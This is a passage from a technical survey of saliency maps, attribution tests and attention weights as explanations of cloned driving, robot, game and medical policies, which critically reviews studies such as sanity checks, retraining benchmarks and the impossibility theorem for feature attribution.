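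The reverse test removes everything and then puts back only the lamp. The probability returns to 0.982, revealing the lamp's effect, which the blank map misses. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses both tests on driving planners with six cameras to look for image regions that are sufficient, meaning the planned path stays nearly the same when only those regions remain, and necessary, meaning the path changes when they are removed.

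Patient records are also harder to perturb than images, because an analyst cannot blur a blood pressure reading as they would an image region. A reading of zero would mean the patient was dead, so the analyst would have to substitute something like a normal value, and the saliency score depends on the value chosen. Gradients also depend on units, so a slope per millimetre of mercury is not comparable with a slope per degree of body temperature until the analyst rescales both.

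### Why raw gradients look noisy

Gradient maps of images tend to look like scattered dots, roughly concentrated around the object. One cause is saturation. As the policy becomes more certain, its output flattens, and the inputs that made it certain fade from the map. The first clone's gradient for the lamp is 1.41 when both inputs are 0.5, but 0.106 when both are 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input.

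Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs. For the first clone, with no lamp and no pedestrian as the baseline, the lamp scores 0.801 and the pedestrian 0.134, which add up to the rise in braking probability from 0.047 to 0.982. The either-or clone is harder to explain, because if the pedestrian registers as 0.9 instead of 1, the lamp receives the entire score, as it is the larger input at every point on the line.

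The other cause is that the gradient can change abruptly. Most image networks compute a function made of many flat pieces joined at creases, and the gradient jumps at each crease. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that when a photograph was changed imperceptibly, the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely, even though the network still classified the image correctly. The method therefore adds random noise to copies of the image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. Using more than 50 copies brings little visible improvement. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), however, some of the noisy copies contain values outside the valid range for a pixel, which adds new noise to the map.

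*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) avoids pixel-level speckle by stopping the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. That layer outputs a stack of coarse grids, often 14 by 14 cells, and each grid responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together and discards negative values. The resulting map is smooth but too coarse to separate a lamp from the dashboard around it.

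Smilkov and colleagues concede that scattered pixels might really be important to a network, in which case smoothing would hide their importance. This could be true of policies. In the game *Seaquest*, Zahavy and colleagues note, a few pixels show whether the submarine has collected a diver, which determines whether surfacing refills its air or loses a life. A good policy should therefore change sharply when those pixels change.

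### Choosing the output to explain

For a photograph classifier, the obvious output to explain is the score of the winning label, but for a policy, the researcher has to choose. A saliency map of the braking logit is used to explain why the policy brakes. A map of the difference between the braking and steering logits is used to explain why it brakes instead of steering, and it can differ from the first map.

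Steering angles are continuous and have a sign. If positive means left, Grad-CAM shows only what pushes the car left, because it discards negative values, so a researcher needs a second map for the right. With integrated gradients, adding up the contributions can mislead on a straight road. If the left lane line contributes five degrees to the right and the right lane line five degrees to the left, the sum is correctly zero, but it would make the lane markings look irrelevant.

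Many newer policies output a whole path. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes one of them, NVIDIA's PilotNet, which began as a steering network. Gradients are computed for a single output number, so someone must decide whether to explain the path's end point, its sideways drift or something else. Yang and colleagues use masking instead and measure the distance between the paths before and after masking. Driving networks may also have other outputs. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) shows separate Grad-CAM maps for the planned path, the detected objects, the predicted motion of other road users and the road layout. A pedestrian highlighted on the detection map may not have influenced the path.

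A saliency map can also miss the influence of earlier frames. A policy that receives four stacked frames has a gradient for each, so a map of the latest frame alone omits what the policy took from the other three. Greydanus and colleagues likewise blur only the current frame, although their agents have a memory. In *Pong*, they found that the map highlighted the agent's own paddle but barely highlighted the approaching ball. They infer that the ball's movements are so predictable that the agent needs little information from each frame. The map is consistent with that explanation, but it would look the same if the agent tracked the ball closely and its memory made up for one blurred frame.

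Saliency maps can flicker on video. The result of Smilkov and colleagues suggests that gradients could differ a good deal between two successive frames that look identical and differ only in camera noise. A viewer might then mistake a jump in the map for a change in the reasons for the policy's action, even though the steering stays constant.

### From game agents to a cloned steering network

In 2016, Zahavy and colleagues included gradient maps in a viewing tool for Atari agents, where clicking on a recorded game state displayed the screen and its map. Two years later, Greydanus and colleagues focused on saliency maps, and one of their experiments closely resembles the brake lamp case. They trained networks by supervised learning to predict an expert agent's moves in three games, after adding a row of "hint pixels" to each frame that encoded the expert's most probable action. Control networks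 received random hints. All the networks played at or above human level, and the team could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. They could tell them apart from the saliency maps in all three games, because the first group's maps highlighted the hints. This is good evidence that a map can expose a shortcut in a cloned policy, at least when the shortcut is in a fixed place away from everything else.

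By then NVIDIA had made maps for PilotNet, a policy cloned from human drivers that predicts steering from a single front-camera image (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*). The method uses no gradient. It averages the activity of all the grids in each convolutional layer. Starting from the last layer, it enlarges the average to the size of the layer before, multiplies the two averages, and repeats this until the map is the size of the image. Bright areas are where every layer was active. They included lane markings, the lower edges of cars, parked cars on a street without markings, and grass at the roadside, while a line of a pedestrian crossing stayed dark.

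That calculation does not use the steering output, so two networks with the same convolutional layers would produce the same saliency map even if their later layers used the lane markings in opposite ways. Bojarski and colleagues therefore tested the effect on steering separately. They cut out the highlighted regions with a margin of 30 pixels, shifted them sideways while keeping the rest of the image in place, and recorded the new steering output. Across 200 images, the median change in steering was almost as large as when they shifted the whole image, and much larger than when they shifted only the background.

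This intervention links the map to the action, which makes the work more convincing than saliency maps alone would be. But it supports the highlighted regions only as a group, so it does not show that PilotNet steers by any particular bush. The team also did not shift other regions of the same size for comparison.

### Recent uses on driving and robot policies

Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, used integrated gradients to compute saliency maps for PilotNet as they adapted it from American to Australian roads, where cars keep left. They averaged the maps over a sample of test images and measured the share of total saliency on each part of the road.

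| Training | Share of saliency on the left | Squared steering error |
|---|---|---|
| American data | 25.3% | 343.59 |
| Mirrored American data | 74.97% | 930.03 |
| American, then Australian data | 41.16% | 4.17 |
| Mirrored American, then Australian data | 53.35% | 3.51 |

The best policy's saliency map put more weight on the left than the original policy's did, but the policy whose map put the most weight there steered by far the worst. Judging adaptation by the maps alone would therefore have meant choosing the wrong policy. A second network design gave the same pattern.

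Saliency maps are still fairly new for vision-language-action models. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the planned path of a driving model with seven cameras and compares two versions of the model's image encoder. One version's maps concentrate more on key objects and highlight a vulnerable road user at the front left who is less apparent in the other version's maps. The paper compares the maps by inspecting examples and does not test whether that person affected the planned path.

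Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, replaced the target object in a robot's view with the image's average colour and measured how much the activity in each layer changed. The change grew through the early and middle layers and shrank in the late ones, near the output. They conclude that information about the object fades before the model outputs an action.

Yang and colleagues test whether saliency maps can predict when a planned path would hit an obstacle. From each map they compute how concentrated the scores are overall, how spread out they are within each camera's view, and how unevenly they fall across the six cameras. These three measures predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three similar measures of the objects in the scene reached only 0.55 to 0.64, so the maps seem to carry information about the planner beyond how busy the road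 is. However, no car drove the planned paths, and a collision here means that a planned path overlapped a recorded obstacle.

### Saliency as a training signal

If a map can reveal that a clone relies on the lamp, training might use one to discourage it. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, add a penalty to the behaviour-cloning loss:

L = L_BC + λ‖(1 − g) ⊙ ψ²‖.

Here ψ is the activity in the policy's last convolutional layer, enlarged to the size of the image, and g is a target map with values near 1 on important objects and near 0 elsewhere. The penalty grows when the network is active where g is near 0, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Earlier methods, such as *GABRIL* (2025), built the target map from recordings of where people looked. Gong and colleagues instead ask a vision-language model which objects matter for the expert's action.

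In a driving simulator, this raised the driving score, which combines success, safety and efficiency, from 47.83 to 62.36 on familiar routes and from 12.20 to 30.17 on new ones. Adding icons of the driver's actions along the top of each image, including a red circle for the brake light, lowered the scores to 44.73 and 26.76 respectively, still ahead of plain cloning and of the methods that used human gaze. With the same method, a real robot arm surrounded by distracting objects lifted a carrot in seven of ten attempts, compared with one of ten for plain cloning.

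The target map g comes from the vision-language model's assessment of the scene and does not describe the policy. The penalty trains the network to produce sensible-looking activity maps, so a map's sensible appearance after training is weaker evidence about what determines the action.

*Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the policy's own saliency, computed from the gradients of its image encoder. During training, the method blends unrelated pictures into each camera image, lightly where saliency is high and heavily where it is low. When backgrounds changed or distracting objects appeared, the success rate fell by 0.60 in simulation and 0.71 on a real robot with ordinary random cropping, but by 0.14 and 0.05 with this method. Most of that gain does not need saliency, since blending at a constant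 strength already reduced the falls to 0.24 and 0.18. The method also risks being circular, because if a policy already relies on the lamp, the blending will leave the lamp mostly unaltered.

Zhuang and colleagues' saliency maps often differed from what people would expect. When the robot lifted a nut, for instance, the highlighted area moved away from the nut. The researchers suspect the policy was also using its other camera, its joint positions and its memory of earlier frames, and note that a policy without memory gave more readable maps.

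### What the method asks for

An engineer can compute a saliency map for a policy that somebody else trained, without changing the policy. Lyu and colleagues needed hand-written rules and an object recogniser to explain their agent's actions, but a gradient map needs only the network and an input. A blurring map does not even need access to the weights.

A saliency map usually takes little computation. A gradient map takes one backward pass, and integrated gradients take 20 to 300 calls to the network. The method behind the PilotNet pictures needs less computation than running the network once, according to *VisualBackProp* (2016), and NVIDIA displayed its output live on a monitor in the test car. Masking needs more computation. Yang and colleagues found that trying every region of six camera images was impractical with a modern planner, so they rank large groups of regions first and then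 search within each group.

Later experiments found that saliency maps can mislead, but even a fallible map helps an engineer who doesn't yet know what to suspect. A camera image has many thousands of pixels, and if the map highlights the dashboard, the engineer can start by masking those pixels.

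## Do saliency maps show what the policy relies on?

Researchers often interpret saliency maps without testing their interpretations. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers on game-playing agents and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. All 46 treated the highlighted regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of what it was doing. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

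Some of the claims come from early work on Atari agents. Zahavy and colleagues, for example, wrote that their *Seaquest* agent shot at a diver because it had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no observation could refute this, because it is unclear what would count as misunderstanding in a network. Their list also includes eight claims by Greydanus and colleagues, none of which was tested further, but it omits that team's hint-pixel experiment. The experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers knew in advance what the maps should highlight.

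### Moving the tunnel and changing the score

To test such claims, Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers set every object's position. Moving an object in ToyBox creates an ordinary game image, unlike blurring part of a screen, which creates an image the game would never draw. They trained agents by reinforcement learning and computed saliency maps from gradients, by blurring, and by covering whole objects with the background colour.

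In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows, and a popular claim is that agents learn to aim at tunnels. The agent's saliency map highlighted the tunnel strongly. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel, but it became weaker when the experimenters shifted the wall left and stronger when they shifted it right. Reflecting the whole scene, including the ball and the paddle, did not restore the pattern either. The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was. The test did not measure the agent's aim, so the agent may still aim at tunnels in some places.

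*Amidar* resembles *Pac-Man*, with the score displayed on the screen. The score was often as salient as the agent's character, so perhaps the agent used it to look up its next move. The team altered the displayed score in four ways, ran 50 samples, and followed the first 1,000 steps of play. These changes reduced the agent's performance by varying amounts, usually because it died early, but the score remained about as salient as before. The table shows how closely changes in reward correlated with changes in the score's saliency, as measured with the object-covering maps.

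| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Random number from 1 to 200, renewed every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed for the whole game at a value from 0 to 200 | 0.041 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at each step | 0.119 |

Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations are statistically insignificant, but their detailed results show that only the fixed score's correlation is insignificant. All four are weak, however, and the largest accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation.

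The saliency map correctly marked the score as important, since altering the score harmed the agent's play. In a cloned policy, the same kind of map might have exposed a shortcut like the brake lamp. But the map did not show how the agent used the score, or which alteration would harm its play most.

The third test concerned the enemies in *Amidar*, which seemed more salient when they were close, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. The researchers compared distance with saliency over 1,000 frames and then changed the enemies' positions. After these moves, the correlations on the object-covering maps were negligible, between −0.063 and 0.039. The researchers report no correlation for the other maps either, but that is too strong for the blurring maps. Before the moves, all five enemies were somewhat more salient on those maps when close, with correlations from −0.19 to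 −0.32. This link mostly disappeared when the researchers set the distances, so something else that varies with distance probably produced it.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but that confirming them requires other evidence, such as experiments. Their agents were not trained by behaviour cloning, but the same limitation applies to cloned policies because saliency methods use only the finished network, regardless of how it was trained.

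### Randomising the weights

Testing one hypothesis at a time is slow, so researchers have looked for general tests of saliency methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the map at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot show what the trained network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

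Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values at each layer of the backward pass, failed. Its maps did not change even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using a network. On a driving video, crisp outlines around cars and pedestrians would look like a convincing explanation, although they could come from the image alone. NVIDIA's maps for PilotNet would fail the first stage of the weight test because they don't use the later layers.

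After the team randomised several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map of a bird photograph still showed the bird, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by each pixel's difference from a baseline, so the picture can show through even when the gradients are random. With a black baseline, a brightly lit pedestrian on a dark road would tend to stand out whatever the policy relied on.

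*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies two faults in the weight test. First, methods score well if their maps change a lot when the weights are randomised, so a method that produces pure noise gets an excellent score, because any two noise maps differ. Plain gradients may have done well partly because they are noisy. Second, the test expects too much change. If the lower layers do not respond to the water in a photograph of a fish, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the water dark in both cases.

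They also found that Guided Backprop, despite failing the weight-randomisation test, did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients when they blurred the highlighted regions and measured the fall in the network's confidence. A map that stays the same when all the weights are randomised is still a poor explanation of what a network has learned, but how much the map changes is not a sound basis for ranking the methods that pass the test.

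### Deleting what the map highlights

Blurring highlighted regions in this way is a deletion test. The experimenter removes the highest-scoring pixels first, and if the map is good, the network's confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank image and puts those pixels back. *Saliency-R1* (2026) still uses both tests to evaluate maps for a vision-language model, changing 5, 15 and 30 per cent of the pixels.

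An image full of holes is unlike anything in the training data, so confidence may fall because the network has lost the evidence it used or because it has never seen such an image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5 per cent when they replaced a random 90 per cent of each image with a constant colour. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the useful information was still there.

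They therefore proposed removing the highlighted pixels from all the training and test images, training a new network, and measuring its accuracy. An example with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, shows why retraining helps. A ranking that put all the useless inputs first looked good in an ordinary deletion test. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless inputs, 75 per cent of the total, had been removed.

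Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did poorly when the new test was applied to three large collections of photographs. Removing the pixels these methods ranked highest did less damage than removing random pixels. An edge detector did at least as well as the three methods.

However, retraining can mislead when the policy is a clone. Suppose a clone brakes only for the dashboard lamp, and a map correctly highlights the lamp. Retraining with the lamp removed from every image produces the second clone in de Haan and colleagues' example, which brakes for the pedestrian and fits the recordings just as well. Accuracy does not fall, so the correct map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant inputs and suggest removing more of the image until accuracy drops. That would show that the lamp and the pedestrian carry the same information, but not which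 one the original clone used.

The holes can also give the new network a clue. If the task is to report whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map highlights the object, and removing it leaves a hole in the same place. The new network can then answer by finding the hole, so the good map gets a bad score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions this weakness, and Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analyse it mathematically in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They fill the holes so that they are hard to detect. With this change, the rankings of saliency methods depended much less on whether the experimenters removed the most or the least important pixels first. It also made retraining unnecessary, which cut computation by up to 99 per cent.

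This answers part of the criticism well because it makes the test images less strange, but it does not remove every bias. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method in the retraining test. Smoothing that method's maps removed the difference, so smoothness alone can improve a score.

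### What the impossibility theorem proves

Integrated gradients and SHAP look trustworthy partly because they satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores of all inputs add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for a baseline, such as a black image or a group of other patients. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no method with both properties is guaranteed to do better than guessing on questions about how the output responds when an input changes.

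A made-up example shows why. Two policies prescribe a strong antibiotic with a probability that depends on only one blood value. The baseline is 1 and the patient's value is 3.

| Blood value | 1 (baseline) | 2 | 3 (patient) | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Policy B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Completeness requires the score to be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for both policies. A doctor might take this positive score to mean that a higher blood value would make the antibiotic more likely, which is true only of policy A. If the probabilities change linearly between the columns, the gradients at the patient's value are 0.2 for policy A and −0.3 for policy B, so the gradients distinguish the two.

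The theorem makes three main assumptions. The input can vary continuously around the current case. The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. And the possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way near the current case and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is true of moderately large neural networks. Now take any two behaviours that a user wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling, and any rule for deciding between them from the input's score. Then

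specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of recognising a falling model, across all such models, and specificity is the same minimum for rising models. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues use the same method as the table, keeping the model fixed near the patient and changing it elsewhere to give the score any value they choose.

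This worst-case result does not imply that the scores mislead for every network trained in practice, and it does not cover methods that lack the two properties. The plain gradient, for example, reliably detects whether an output is sensitive to small enough changes in an input. The team trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three collections of images. They then tested whether each method could tell if raising an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

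The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it seems, because the experimenters changed one pixel at a time. A driving engineer wants to know whether the policy relies on a whole pedestrian, and a map that is useless for single pixels could still highlight the right region. The results for tabular data are more relevant to a prescribing policy that receives a list of symptoms and laboratory values. They favour the simpler methods, though nobody can know in advance whether such a method will work for a particular network.

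Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times with different inputs. For ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90 per cent reliability whether a 5 per cent change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1 per cent, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method cannot search a whole camera image and someone still has to choose what to test.

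### Sensible maps from a fragile robot policy

The tests so far used game agents and classifiers. Zhuang and colleagues compared the saliency maps of three kinds of cloned robot policy on a two-arm task. One arm has to take the lid off a box, pick up a hammer and pass it on, while the other clears a bin and puts the hammer in it. The first policy uses only the current observation, the second is a recurrent network that retains information from earlier ones, and the third is a diffusion policy, which also uses past observations and produces movements by refining random noise step by step.

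The maps for the policy without memory looked most sensible to the researchers. For example, its map for the left arm's wrist camera highlighted the handle of the lid. The other two policies' maps often highlighted things that seemed irrelevant. The table gives success rates in simulation after training with saliency-guided image blending.

| Policy | Familiar scenes | Changed backgrounds | Distracting objects |
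|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Recurrent | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Diffusion | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The policy with the most sensible saliency maps almost always failed when the background changed. It was also the weakest in familiar scenes, but that explains only part of the gap between it and the diffusion policy. Its success rate fell to about a tenth of its level in familiar scenes, while the diffusion policy's fell to about two thirds.

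The researchers judged the maps by eye, from a few selected examples, and the policies differ in many ways besides their maps. Across all four simulated tasks, changing the background lowered the success rate by 0.21 for both the policy without memory and the recurrent policy, and by 0.16 for the diffusion policy. The comparison shows that a sensible map does not guarantee a robust policy, but it does not establish that sensible maps are a sign of a fragile one.

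The way the maps were made may explain some of the mismatch. Zhuang and colleagues compute saliency for the output of the image encoder, the part of the network that summarises each camera image, rather than for the robot's movement. The encoder can respond strongly to the handle while the rest of the policy gives more weight to the joint positions or another camera.

### Maps of medical images

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven saliency methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing. Their deletion tests removed parts of an image in four ways. Three replaced a region with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the region from the network's calculation, which is possible because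 the network is a transformer and processes an image as separate patches.

The numbers below are the network's average confidence during deletion, so a lower number means a better map. Gradient attention rollout combines gradients with the network's attention weights, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Method | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
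| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, even the best method was barely better than a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, the methods were clearly better than chance. Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking depends on the removal method, but the same two methods ranked highest every time, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error. The removal method had more effect on whether a map beat a random order at all than on how the methods ranked.

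In one illustrated malignant case, all the maps made for a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion, yet the methods' deletion scores differed substantially. A radiologist could not have told from the maps alone which method was more faithful. The network was right in only 57 per cent of the test cases, which limits its medical use but does not invalidate the comparison, because a faithful map should also show what a mediocre network relies on.

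Another test is whether a map finds the abnormality. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) applies this test to pneumonia and pneumothorax (collapsed lung). A map that matches an expert's outline is plausible, but it may overlap with the lesion only because the lesion has strong edges. If the map doesn't match, it may be wrong, or the network may be relying on something else, such as a watermark on the X-ray. The paper also repeats the weight test and finds that Guided Backprop passes, although it failed for Adebayo and colleagues. A method's result on one network and dataset is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave on another.

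These networks identify diseases, not treatments, so the findings apply only indirectly to prescribing policies. A treatment policy may also depend on the patient's age, earlier drugs and laboratory values, and a map that correctly highlights a tumour would not explain how these factors affect the treatment choice.

### Using a map to find faults

Defenders of saliency maps can reply that engineers use them to find bugs, which doesn't require a full explanation. The three tested claims in the survey by Atrey and colleagues support this. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their visualisations that an agent playing *Ms. Pac-Man* had memorised its routes. When they placed an extra pellet beside a route it had followed in training, the agent went past without collecting it. They also turned the triangular formation of ships in *Space Invaders* upside down, and the agent playing that game kept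 shooting from its usual side and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a *Seaquest* agent had not learned to surface for air, and when they watched it play, it died mostly of suffocation.

A false alarm from a saliency map leads to one unnecessary experiment. Missing a fault can be much worse, because engineers are less likely to test an input the map doesn't highlight. If a clone brakes for either the lamp or the pedestrian, its blank map would give them no reason to test either. Maps are therefore more useful for adding tests to a list than for removing them.

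The tests can also be improved by keeping the altered images realistic. In a driving simulator, an engineer can remove a pedestrian and redraw the street behind, as Atrey and colleagues did with objects in their games. This is harder with recorded video, because the engineer has to guess what was behind the pedestrian.

### Noise and the view of a whole policy

Raw gradient saliency maps are noisy, but cleaning up a map does not necessarily make it more accurate. Hooker and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of an image, using 15 copies of each. In their retraining test, it did no better than a random ranking, and for gradients and integrated gradients it did worse than a single map. Squaring the scores before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random. One possible reason is that positive and negative scores cancel in an ordinary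 average, though the researchers leave the explanation open. Guided Backprop also produces crisp maps, but that does not show they are accurate.

Saliency maps are local by definition, as their critics say. In *Breakout*, moving the wall sideways was enough to change the map. Averaging maps over noisy copies of an input doesn't make them less local, because the copies all show the same scene. Averaging over many different scenes, as Mehraban and colleagues did for their steering policies, gives a more global view, but their averages were a poor guide to which policy steered best.

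Averaging also favours things that stay in one place. A dashboard lamp occupies the same pixels in every frame, so its scores add up, whereas pedestrians appear all over the image and their scores spread into a faint blur. An average map is therefore quite good at revealing fixed shortcuts but poor at showing how the policy responds to pedestrians. Adding up the scores by object instead of by pixel would correct this, but the average could still hide what the policy relies on in rare conditions. If a policy relies on the lamp only in rain, and 2 per cent of the frames show rain, the lamp's average score will be small even if all braking in the rain depends on it. An engineer could find this by averaging the rainy frames separately, but only if they already suspected that rain mattered.

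## Is attention inside the network a better explanation?

Researchers compute a saliency map from outside the network to estimate what influenced the output. The network computes attention weights when choosing an action, so researchers can display them without estimating anything. Attention weights are therefore an attractive explanation if a large weight means a large influence.

### From scores to a weighted sum

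An attention layer works on a list of items, such as cells of an image, words or hospital visits. Each item is a vector, which is a list of numbers. The network computes a query vector, which stands for what to look for, and gives every item a key, to compare with the query, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. It computes all three by multiplying vectors by matrices that it learned in training. *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (2025), which models patient records, states the standard formula:

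softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ gives each item a score, which is high when its key matches the query. Longer vectors tend to give larger scores, and dividing by √d offsets this. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

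Suppose a driving policy has three items with scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division. To keep the arithmetic short, each value is a single number.

| Item | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake lamp | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.245 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Road sign | 0 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.09 |

The output is 0.82. An attention map would highlight the lamp, which adds nothing to the output, while the pedestrian supplies 0.73 of it. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several repairs, one of which is to consider the size of the value as well as the attention weight.

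That repair gives the lamp a score of zero, which can also mislead. If the lamp is deleted from the list, softmax divides its weight between the other two items and the output triples to 2.46. Deleting the pedestrian lowers it to 0.12. The lamp adds nothing to the sum, but it reduces the pedestrian's weight, so removing it changes the output more than removing either of the other items. An item's contribution to the sum can therefore differ from the effect of removing it, and the weight alone is not enough to determine either.

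### The bottleneck

In most networks, attention is one of several routes from the input to the output. Mott and colleagues built their Atari agents so that attention is the only route from the current screen to the network that chooses the action. A convolutional network with memory turns each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has a key of 8 numbers and a value of 120, both followed by the same 64-number code for the cell's position. The action network, which is also recurrent, produces four queries from its state after the previous frame. Each query yields a map of weights and an answer, which is the weighted sum of all the values. The action network receives these answers, the queries, and the last action and reward, but never the grid itself. The grid's values, which hold 64,800 numbers without the position codes, therefore reach it only as four answers of 184 numbers each.

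Because the keys and values include position codes, a query can match either content or position. A "what" query looks for content, such as an enemy, anywhere on the screen, and the answer includes its position. A "where" query returns whatever is at a particular position. In the racing game *Enduro*, one query scanned the horizon and then followed approaching cars, increasingly by matching their content. Another covered the road ahead of the player's car, mostly by matching position.

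Across 57 games, the attention agent's median score was 407.1 per cent of a human player's, compared with 284.5 per cent for a similar agent without attention or memory and 45.0 per cent for one with memory only. The bottleneck therefore did not reduce performance overall, though it did in some games. In *Battle Zone*, the attention agent scored 2.1 per cent and the agent without attention scored 151.9 per cent.

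Mott and colleagues also tested whether the maps are related to the agent's behaviour. They painted an extra fish into the image of *Seaquest*, at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached and fired. The fish survived because it existed only in the image, and the agent turned back and fired again. In another test, they set every attention weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero. The agents then scored 88 per cent of their usual result in *Breakout*, 89 per cent in *Ms. Pac-Man*, 98 per cent in *Space Invaders* and 116 per cent in *Seaquest*. Mott and colleagues conclude that performance does not degrade. The figures fit that conclusion, but with error margins of 11 to 29 points they would also fit a modest loss in the first two games.

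Because of the bottleneck, a cell with zero weight in all four maps cannot pass its value to the action network on that frame, whatever the later layers do. Ordinary attention doesn't guarantee this. However, the grid's cells do not correspond exactly to places on the screen. The vision network's memory mixes neighbouring cells at every frame, so information about an enemy can drift some way from where the enemy appears. The action network also remembers earlier answers, so earlier frames can still affect its action. And a cell with a high weight may still have a value that contributes little, as the lamp did.

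An ordinary transformer gives no such guarantee. It stacks many attention layers, each with several sets of weights called heads, and a direct connection that the weights don't show also carries each item's vector around every layer. After the first layer, each vector is a blend of several items, so by the last layer the one labelled "pedestrian" may mostly contain information about the lamp. In *STAR*, Zhao and colleagues altered the activity inside a robot policy and compared its attention maps before and after. The maps in three late layers looked similar, and the share of attention on the target object stayed close to its original value, so anyone relying on the maps would have missed the change.

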